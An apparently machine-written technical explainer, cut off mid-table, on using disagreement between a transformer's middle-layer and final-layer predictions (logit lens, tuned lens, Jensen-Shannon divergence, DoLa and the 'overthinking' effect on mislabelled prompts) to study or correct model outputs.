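# Using disagreement between a transformer's middle and final layers to correct its output

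## How a transformer's layers build up a prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. It computes those probabilities through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and in ordinary use only the last layer's result is turned into a prediction. But researchers can also turn a middle layer's result into a prediction, and the two predictions often differ. Several methods use that difference to correct the model's output, or to train the model further, without anyone supplying the right answer. Some methods move the output away from the middle layer's prediction, while others move it closer. The main open question is which approach makes sense, and when.

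### The residual stream

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text in its own way. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside language models.

For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that the layers then update. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in context by letting the vector at each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, but not later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, describes attention as mainly moving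 and combining information between positions, and MLPs as often retrieving facts.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, an arrangement that engineers call a residual connection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for the running total: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The value of that total at one token position, after a given layer, is the hidden state. In symbols, with $h_0$ for the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention and the MLP of layer $k$ add, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

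$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling. Some MLP neurons and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) appear to remove information from the stream by reading it and writing out its negative.

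### From hidden state to probabilities

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write the step for a model with $L$ layers as

$$(z_1, \dots, z_{|V|}) = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L).$$

The results $z$ are the logits, one raw score per token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

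$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, Vancouver, Victoria and Surrey, and the prompt "The capital of British Columbia is" gives them logits of 2.00, 1.78 and 0.39 (invented for this example). Their exponentials are about 7.39, 5.93 and 1.48, which add up to 14.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the model always outputs the most likely token, it will answer Vancouver, the bigger and better-known city, even though the capital is Victoria. To produce a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

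The final hidden state is a sum, so each layer contributes to each logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to trace how attention affects a prediction. The logit for a word is the dot product of the final vector and that word's vector in the unembedding matrix, so every attention output raises or lowers the logit. Normalisation complicates this slightly, but Barez and colleagues argue that for a fixed input it is close to a simple rescaling, which leaves the relative contributions unchanged.

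### Stopping early

The hidden state after layer 10 has the same size as the one after layer 40 and is an unfinished version of the same sum, so it can also be fed to the unembedding matrix. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes this as a consequence of the residual view, which allows a hidden state from any layer to be treated as the last layer's output. The result is the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). Taking a prediction from a middle layer in this way is called an early exit. The simplest method is the logit lens, which uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix.

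A prediction can be computed from a middle layer, but it may not make sense. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method that subtracts a middle layer's prediction from the final one, gives a reason to expect that it often will. Residual connections make hidden states change gradually from layer to layer, so early exits, which take predictions from earlier layers, can work even in models without special training for them.

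The extreme case is to stop before the first layer, which Elhage and colleagues analyzed as a "zero-layer transformer". Without attention, such a model can use only the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". For the British Columbia prompt, it would have to predict from the word "is" alone.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured how predictions change across the layers of four open models. They gave the models passages of English Wikipedia cut off at random points and used a trained readout to record the top-ranked token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of the first-layer top tokens had been replaced by the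 final layer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model with little context does best by relying on overall word frequency, and that later layers replace these early guesses as context accumulates. Predictions of function words and punctuation tend to settle at earlier layers than predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Readouts might mislead, but Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use them. The readouts had suggested that when models answer multiple-choice questions, the first half of the layers brings the valid options (A, B, C, D) to the top and the rest choose among them. To check this in Pythia-6.9B, they took a hidden state from a task whose valid answers were "positive" and "negative" and substituted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the swap was in the early layers, but answered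 "positive" or "negative" when it was in the later layers. The change came at about the depth the readouts had indicated.

The idea that each layer refines the output of the one before it goes back to papers on residual networks from 2017 and 2018, according to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026).

Engineers first built early exits to save computation. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) let a model stop at the first layer where a confidence score passed a threshold, and generated text up to three times as fast. One test used an 8-layer model and an idealised rule that stopped as soon as a layer's top token matched the final layer's. The model needed only 1.53 layers per token on average, with almost no loss in quality.

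Some recent designs drop the plain sum used in standard transformers. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, uses "attention residuals", which retrieve earlier results selectively "rather than accumulating them uniformly", according to the launch announcement by Kimi (2026). *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) formally describes this as replacing the fixed sum of everything before a layer with a mixture whose weights are learned. DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open model, keeps a residual path but makes it wider, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In a model with attention residuals, the vector halfway through the layers is no longer simply an unfinished version of the last one, so reading it as a prediction would need new evidence. The GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models that Gupta and colleagues studied all keep the plain sum.

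### Measuring a disagreement

Disagreement between layers is an error to avoid when the goal is speed, but methods that correct a model's output use it, so they need a way to measure it. Suppose a middle layer gives the distribution in the first column of numbers below for the British Columbia prompt.

| Token | Middle layer | Final layer | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
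| Victoria | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.275 |
| Surrey | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 |

The usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

which is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $q$ when the tokens in fact follow $p$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order of the two matters. With the final layer as $p$ and the middle layer as $q$, the divergence is 0.210 nats; the other way round it is 0.191. It also has no upper limit. If $q$ gives a token almost no probability and $p$ gives it a fair amount, the value can grow as large as one likes.

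The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

In the example, the final layer's divergence from the midpoint is

$$0.50 \ln \tfrac{0.50}{0.55} + 0.40 \ln \tfrac{0.40}{0.275} + 0.10 \ln \tfrac{0.10}{0.175} \approx 0.046,$$

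and the middle layer's is

$$0.60 \ln \tfrac{0.60}{0.55} + 0.15 \ln \tfrac{0.15}{0.275} + 0.25 \ln \tfrac{0.25}{0.175} \approx 0.050.$$

The average of the two is about 0.048 nats. Victoria accounts for 0.029 of that, Surrey for 0.017 and Vancouver for only 0.002.

The JSD is at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693, so 0.048 is only about 7% of the maximum, even though the probability of the correct answer has more than doubled. The JSD sums the change over all tokens, so a small total can include a large change in the probability of the correct token.

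### A signal without labels

The 0.048 nats can be calculated by running the model on the prompt, without looking up the capital of British Columbia. In this sense the difference between layers is a self-supervision signal, because it comes from the model's own computation and is available for every token the model processes, whether or not anyone knows the right answer. DoLa, for instance, uses neither retrieved documents nor further training. But both predictions come from the same weights and the same prompt, so comparing layers cannot supply the right answer if no layer contains any trace of it.

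The signal has two uses. One is to correct the output while the model is generating text. At each step, a formula combines the two distributions into a third, and the model picks the next token from that. The weights don't change, so turning off the formula restores the model's original behavior.

The other is training, which uses the difference between the distributions as a loss and permanently adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the JSD as its loss, though not between layers, and notes that the loss for each token has an upper limit however far apart the two distributions are. It also holds one distribution, the teacher, fixed, so training changes only the other. When the distributions come from different layers of one network (a form of self-distillation), the choice of which layer is the teacher must be made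 separately, because the JSD is symmetric.

### Draft or spoiled answer

The choice of direction depends on what one takes the earlier prediction to be.

The middle layer's prediction may be a cruder draft of the final one. On this reading, the early and middle layers supply what is grammatical, frequent or loosely associated with the prompt, and the later layers add the facts. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same through the layers, presumably because a well-known city in the right place is always a plausible continuation, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the later layers. The British Columbia numbers follow the same pattern. Between the middle layer and the final one, Victoria gains 0.25 and Vancouver loses 0.10, but Vancouver is still ahead in the final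 layer. If the later layers changed the prediction in the right direction but not far enough, the remedy is to extend that change, moving the output further from the middle layer's prediction.

Alternatively, the earlier prediction may be a correct answer that later layers spoiled. Halawi and colleagues gave eleven language models prompts containing worked examples with deliberately wrong labels, followed by a new case to classify. Up to a certain layer, accuracy was about the same as with correct labels, but after that it fell. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, a prediction taken after layer 16 was more accurate than the full model's on all but one of the datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", and conjecture that the model has the right answer available and then imitates the wrong ones in the prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026)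 looks for the same effect without misleading examples, tracking models as they count characters to find the point at which the correct answer "gets suppressed". If later layers did spoil a correct answer, pushing the output further in the direction they moved it makes it worse, and the correction should move it back toward the earlier prediction.

The size of a disagreement does not show which layer's prediction is better. If we swap the two columns of the example, so that the middle layer gives Victoria a probability of 0.40 and the final layer gives it 0.15, the JSD is still 0.048 nats, but the middle layer's prediction is now the better one.

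## Reading a prediction out of a middle layer

Comparing a middle layer with the final one requires choosing a readout, the procedure that turns the middle layer's hidden state into a distribution over tokens. Different readouts of the same hidden state give different distributions, so some of the disagreement between layers can come from the readout rather than the model.

### The logit lens

The logit lens follows from the residual sum. The final hidden state is the hidden state after a middle layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add, so the final logits are

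$$z = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

Softmax then turns the result into probabilities, as it does at the final layer. The method needs no training or data. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the distributions move fairly steadily toward the final answer from layer to layer.

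The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. In principle, a model could rotate its hidden states at an early layer and rotate them back near the end without changing its output, and the lens would return nonsense for the layers in between. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the logit lens assumes that all layers share one coordinate system, which works near the output but often fails earlier.

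Belrose and colleagues found evidence that, on ordinary text, later layers tend to improve the prediction in small steps. For every layer of Pythia-6.9B, they compared the layer's update with the direction that would most quickly reduce the model's error. The two pointed in at least slightly similar directions 95% of the time or more, but the match was weak (the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, never exceeded 0.05). When they deleted layers one at a time, only deleting the first did much damage. These results are averages, so later layers can still make some answers worse, as Halawi and colleagues found.

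Even when the lens works, later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, as Lincroft and colleagues point out.

### Where the logit lens fails

In several models, the logit lens gives no plausible predictions through most of the layers. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to fix this by running the middle hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it, but this helped only partly.

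BLOOM and OPT-125M fail in a different way. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top prediction is often the token the model has just read, such as "is" for the prompt "The capital of British Columbia is". *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) describes one way this can happen in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Its earliest hidden states are still close to the input embedding, so decoding them with that matrix gives back the input token.

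A lens can also be biased even when it gives sensible words. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. An unbiased lens would give the same averages as the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The same measure between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different sizes, is only 0.0068 bits.

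Because of bias, changes in the prediction trajectory don't always show the model revising its prediction in response to evidence in the text. If the lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 on average, we can expect that probability to rise by the final layer without looking at the text, so evidence in the text can't explain the average rise.

Part of the trouble is representational drift, in which the same feature can take a different form at different depths. Belrose and colleagues measured this drift in Pythia-12B by comparing the covariance matrices of the hidden states at each layer. A covariance matrix shows how much each entry of the hidden state varies and which entries vary together. Matrices from layers farther apart were less similar, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from the ones just before it.

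A few entries of the hidden state also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia-12B, two of these outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. Removing an outlier can badly damage a model's performance, so a readout that depends on one could fail at a given layer because the outlier is present or absent there, even if the hidden state contains a good prediction.

### Building the tuned lens

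Belrose and colleagues repair the logit lens in three steps. They start with the choice of zero for the missing updates. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, zero is a poor guess, and the lens feeds the unembedding matrix something it never receives in normal use. So they add a learned constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

A constant cannot undo drift, which changes the directions in which features lie. The next step is therefore a learned change of basis, a matrix $A_\ell$ that maps the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the final layer:

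$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. Each layer has its own translator, and the model's weights, including the unembedding matrix, stay fixed.

The last step is to train the translators. With $p_L$ for the final layer's distribution and $q_\ell$ for the lens's, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)\big],$$

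averaged over many token positions. The target is the final layer's own distribution, not the token that actually came next. Training therefore needs no labels, and a translator gains nothing by learning facts that the model itself lacks.

Every translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with about 262,000 tokens per step, or roughly 66 million in total. The text comes from the model's validation set where that is available, split into chunks of 2,048 tokens. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, and a small weight decay keeps the parameters from growing too large. Training all the translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

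### Testing the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues first checked how well the lens predicts text, using the standard measure, perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the predictions were on average as good as an even choice among ten tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It was also much less biased. Paulo and colleagues later found the same improvement in perplexity on two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV, which suggests that the method depends on the residual stream and not on attention.

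A trained lens could predict well by using a pattern in the hidden state that the later layers ignore. To test whether the lens uses the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output. They erased each direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with its average, then measured how much this changed the lens's output and the output of the model's remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

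They also tested whether changing a hidden state moved the lens's prediction and the model's output toward the same words. In Pythia-160M, they took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a different text. The two shifts matched better at later layers, and the match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This is fairly good evidence that the lens reads features the model uses, though it comes from two small models.

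A tuned lens also still works after moderate changes to the model. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA-13B and used it on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens's output diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than that of a lens trained on Vicuna directly. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses. A translator trained for one layer also usually works on neighbouring layers, but it works less well the more the layers' covariance matrices differ.

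### Translation error and real disagreement

The British Columbia example shows how much the choice of readout can matter. The middle layer gave Vancouver 0.60, Victoria 0.15 and Surrey 0.25. Suppose these figures came from the logit lens, and that the later layers add 0.69 to Victoria's logit on every prompt. A learned offset would add that 0.69 in advance. If we ignore normalisation, this doubles Victoria's weight relative to the others, and the corrected middle prediction is about 0.52 for Vancouver, 0.26 for Victoria and 0.22 for Surrey.

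The JSD between the middle and final layers then falls from 0.048 nats to 0.019. About 60% of the original disagreement therefore came from decoding a middle hidden state as if it were a final one and had nothing to do with this prompt.

With the logit lens, a method that moves the output away from the middle layer's prediction would treat the constant 0.69 as part of what the later layers computed, and would raise Victoria on every prompt, including the ones where it is wrong. A method that moves the output back toward the middle layer's prediction would lower Victoria on every prompt, even where it is right.

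The tuned lens removes this kind of error, but it is trained to match the final layer's prediction regardless of why the two layers disagree. If later layers often replace a large city with the capital, for example, the affine map might learn part of that step. The readout would then favour the capital at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. The tuned lens therefore shows how well a simple map can predict the final output from a middle hidden state, not what the model would output if it stopped there.

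The two lenses are informative in opposite cases. When the logit lens agrees with the final layer, that is good evidence that the prediction has already formed, because no one trained the lens to agree. When it disagrees, the middle layer may hold a different prediction, or the lens may have translated it badly. A disagreement from the tuned lens is more likely to be real, because that lens was trained to match the final layer. It could still be a translation error, since an affine map trained on ordinary text may translate unusual inputs badly.

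One result shows why this is useful. Belrose and colleagues repeated Halawi and colleagues' experiment, in which the worked examples in the prompt have wrong labels, on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models that the logit lens could not read. In a task about how the meanings of two sentences relate, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer and then fell to chance level by the final one. The lens had learned to imitate the final layer and still gave better answers than the final layer did. That makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a translation error. (Belrose and colleagues also used tuned-lens trajectories to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input.)

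### Trained exit heads

A third option is to give the middle layer its own output head, a new matrix that turns its hidden state directly into logits. *AdaDecode* (2025) keeps the rest of the model frozen and trains such heads with the same objective as the tuned lens, minimising the KL divergence from the final layer's prediction. When applied to middle layers, the final layer's head mostly gave low probabilities to the tokens that the model went on to generate, whereas the trained heads gave many of those tokens high probabilities.

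A tuned lens differs from a new unembedding matrix mainly in size. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, a tuned-lens matrix has about 17 million numbers, whereas a new unembedding matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 205 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix took considerably more steps and often ended with worse perplexity.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports how often different heads on Mistral 7B chose the same token as the full model, which gives an idea of how much difference a trained head makes.

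| Exit point | Final layer's head, untrained for this layer | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| Block 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| Block 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |

With the untrained head at block 15, the middle and final layers appear to disagree on 94.5% of tokens. Training the head reduces this to 69.8%, so at least some of the disagreement came from the readout. Even 69.8% is probably too high, because each head trained on only 8,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what Belrose and colleagues used. But some of the improvement may come from heads learning to perform part of the later layers' computation.

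The training target also matters. In the same experiments, heads trained to predict a single token at each position did better than heads trained to match the whole final distribution. A single-token target may be better when the goal is speed, because only the chosen token counts, but a method that compares layers also uses the probabilities of the other tokens. If the target is the correct token rather than the model's own choice, the head can also learn things that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues avoided this risk by training on the model's distribution.

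Other developers train the middle layers along with the heads. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) did this with recursive transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. It added a loss that pulls the earlier outputs toward the final one, which serves as a fixed teacher. The earlier outputs improved, but the training also changed the model, so its exits cannot be used to determine what the original model's middle layers contained.

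### What the lenses miss

The tuned lens improves on the logit lens mostly in earlier layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* gives an example in which a model reading "best of times" comes to favour "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant steps only at layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens shows them from layer 3, where one unit promotes "worst". At layer 5, another unit decodes to "opposite".

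The choice between the logit lens and a tuned lens hardly matters for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, reports no significant effect on its results from replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts. This check was exploratory, used a single training run per model, and covered only yes-or-no questions.

Neither lens finds everything that affects the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which can make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms. Nadaf made each vector by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. Adding the vector to the hidden state on a new prompt often produced the right answer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though the logit lens almost never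 placed the right answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens decoded answers only around layers 28 to 32.

Nadaf then tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. But this version rescales and shifts each entry of the hidden state separately, so it cannot rotate one layer's coordinates into another's, and the result is only weak evidence about the full tuned lens. A more flexible method, a small neural network trained to find the answer in the hidden state, succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. In those cases, the hidden state contained the answer in a form that the logit lens could not decode.

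A correction that returns to a middle layer's prediction can use only what the readout decodes from the hidden state. If the hidden state contains the right answer in a form the readout can't decode, going back to that layer does not recover it. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap: a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, recovered information about the answer much earlier than the logit lens did.

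Skipping the readout and measuring the distance between hidden states instead can mislead, as Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) show in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They gave three models pairs of sentences that used a word in different senses, such as "bank" in "the bank of the river" and in a sentence about depositing money. They then compared the word's hidden states layer by layer. The hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the predictions read from them kept diverging until the end. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence between the predictions rose from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers.

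Scott and colleagues used the logit lens, so drift may have distorted their figures for the middle layers. But when they swapped late hidden states between the two contexts, around 95% of the model's top ten predictions changed to match the other context. Two hidden states can point in similar directions and still lead to very different outputs.

Readouts from several layers can also contain information that the same tokens' final logits have lost. *What do your logits know?* tested this with models that take both images and text. The researchers asked each model whether an image contained a certain object, then trained simple classifiers to recover other details from the model's internal values. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier given only the final logits for "Yes" and "No" identified the object's colour with 14% accuracy, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 62% with the tuned lens's values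 for the same two tokens at every layer, and to 85% with the best single hidden state.

The final layer had kept much of this information in its logits for other tokens, which weakens the case for comparing layers. A classifier given the same number of values, all from the top-ranked final logits, also reached 85% on colour. These experiments show that the information can be recovered, but not that it would help a correction choose a better token.

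### Readouts of something other than the next token

Two readouts from 2026 give up on predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the effect of small changes. For each layer, it measures how a slight change to the hidden state would alter the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over many prompts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$. With $N$ for the model's final normalisation, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the readout as

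$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, N(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

The formula is close to the tuned lens's, but $J_\ell$ is a measured average effect, whereas $A_\ell$ is trained to make the readout match the final distribution. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens's top tokens may be words that the model is likely to produce several tokens from now. Barez and colleagues similarly say that the J-lens describes how a hidden state influences outputs, while the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token. If the J-lens's top token is "Victoria" and the final layer's is "the", both may be right, since the model may write "the" next and "Victoria" later.

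The evidence on the J-lens's quality is mixed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B the core claims of the paper that introduced the J-lens. But *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens was first shown to work well on GPT-2 models, so there may be less translation error to correct in them.

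*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that process images. These models cut an image into patches and convert each patch into a vector, or visual token, that the language model processes like any other token. LatentLens compares a visual token with stored hidden states from about three million image captions and returns the closest matches, instead of decoding through the unembedding matrix. GPT-5 judged whether the words from each method described the patch, and its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones. Across 15 models, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

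They also trained tuned lenses on four of the models. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged across layers.

| Language model and image encoder | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Change from tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 72.3 | 34.3 | 25.2 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 74.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 | −3.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 77.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
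| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 62.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 | +1.8 |

The tuned lens helped slightly in one model and did worse than the logit lens in the other three. In OLMo-7B with CLIP, it raised scores at the early layers but lowered them by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31.

A likely reason is that Krojer and colleagues trained these models to produce captions, with a loss that covered only the caption's tokens. The training didn't reward sensible next-token predictions at image patches, so a tuned lens that imitates the final layer there learns to reproduce an output with no clear meaning. Even a plausible prediction may not describe the patch. Where an image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens gave possible continuations such as "es" or "potato".

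## When middle and final layers disagree, and which one is right

When a readout shows that two layers disagree, researchers need known correct answers to tell which one is right. They have checked layers' predictions against such answers on ordinary text and on prompts designed to mislead. The final layer is usually more accurate, but on some kinds of prompts it is much less accurate than a middle layer.

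### Names and dates settle late

Before designing DoLa, Chuang and colleagues looked at how the 32-layer LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The model correctly replied that Wole Soyinka won in 1986. For each token of the reply, they used the logit lens to get a distribution from every second earlier layer, then computed the JSD between each of these and the final layer's distribution.

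For the name and the year, the JSD stayed very high into the last few layers. For function words such as "was" and "in", and for words copied from the question, such as "Nobel Prize", it was very small from the middle layers on. Chuang and colleagues infer that the model may still be adding factual knowledge in its last layers, while its predictions for easy tokens settle much earlier. This is a single example, and the logit lens may decode rare names less accurately than common words. But the pattern fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that function words settle earlier than nouns.

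Other researchers have since turned late settling into a measurement. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the first layer from which the JSD to the final layer stays below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\ell^{\star} = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\ell'}, p_L) < \tau \ \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}.$$

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) calls tokens that settle in the last part of the network "deep-thinking tokens" and measures reasoning effort by their share of a response. But *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* points out that so many tokens settle late that lateness alone doesn't identify the ones that matter for the answer.

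### The final layer is better on average

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces another correction method, measures how well each layer predicts the tokens in 200 true claims from FACTOR, a benchmark of factual statements. It tests every layer of three LLaMA-2 base models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The loss at layer $\ell$ is $-\ln p_\ell(w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the claim's actual next token. In all three models, the final layer had a lower loss than any earlier layer.

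This is to be expected, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss of the final layer's prediction and does not directly reward a good prediction at layer 20.

A model can still give the wrong answer when its later layers lower the loss on the right one. In the British Columbia example, the loss on Victoria falls from 1.90 at the middle layer to 0.92 at the final layer, and the model still answers Vancouver. The result supports the view that later layers move the prediction in a good direction on average, but it doesn't show that they stop too soon, so a method that pushes further in that direction needs separate evidence.

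Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which makes the middle layers look less accurate than the tuned lens does. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model, measuring how often each layer's top-ranked token was the actual next token. After six layers, the logit lens was right 8.6% of the time and the tuned lens 16.2%. At the second-to-last layer the figures were 34.4% and 37.3%, and at the last layer both were 39.0%. So a better readout reduces the final layer's lead, but the final layer is still more accurate.

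The same measurements also indicate how many errors the earlier layers might help correct. The correct token never ranked first at any layer for 53.0% of tokens, so it ranked first at least once for the other 47.0%. The final layer was right on 39.0%, so for about 8% of all tokens, or roughly one in eight of the model's errors, an earlier layer ranked the correct token first and the final layer did not. This count is generous, because a model that changes its guess several times between layers will sometimes land on the right token by luck.

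### Prompts with wrong labels

The best-known case of the final layer doing worse is Halawi and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled examples. They used fourteen text-classification datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment and sorting news by topic, and included up to 40 examples in each prompt. In the main condition, they shifted the labels by a fixed rule, so that a given class always had the same wrong label. For example, every sports story might be labelled "business".

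Accuracy here means calibrated accuracy over 1,000 prompts per dataset and setting. With two classes, an answer counts as correct if the right label's probability is above its median across the dataset, which stops a model's general preference for one label from distorting the score. With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 0.28 compared with correct ones. Random labels lowered it by only 0.15, and prompts with half the labels wrong by 0.12, so the model was mostly copying the wrong labels rather than getting confused by them. In tasks with more than two labels, its preference for the shifted label grew steadily with the number of examples and had doubled by 40.

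Halawi and colleagues use "critical layers" to mean the point where accuracy with wrong labels splits from accuracy with correct ones. Its position depended on the model but hardly on the task. The split came between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B.

They switched off parts of the late layers to find the cause. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

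| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Wrong | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
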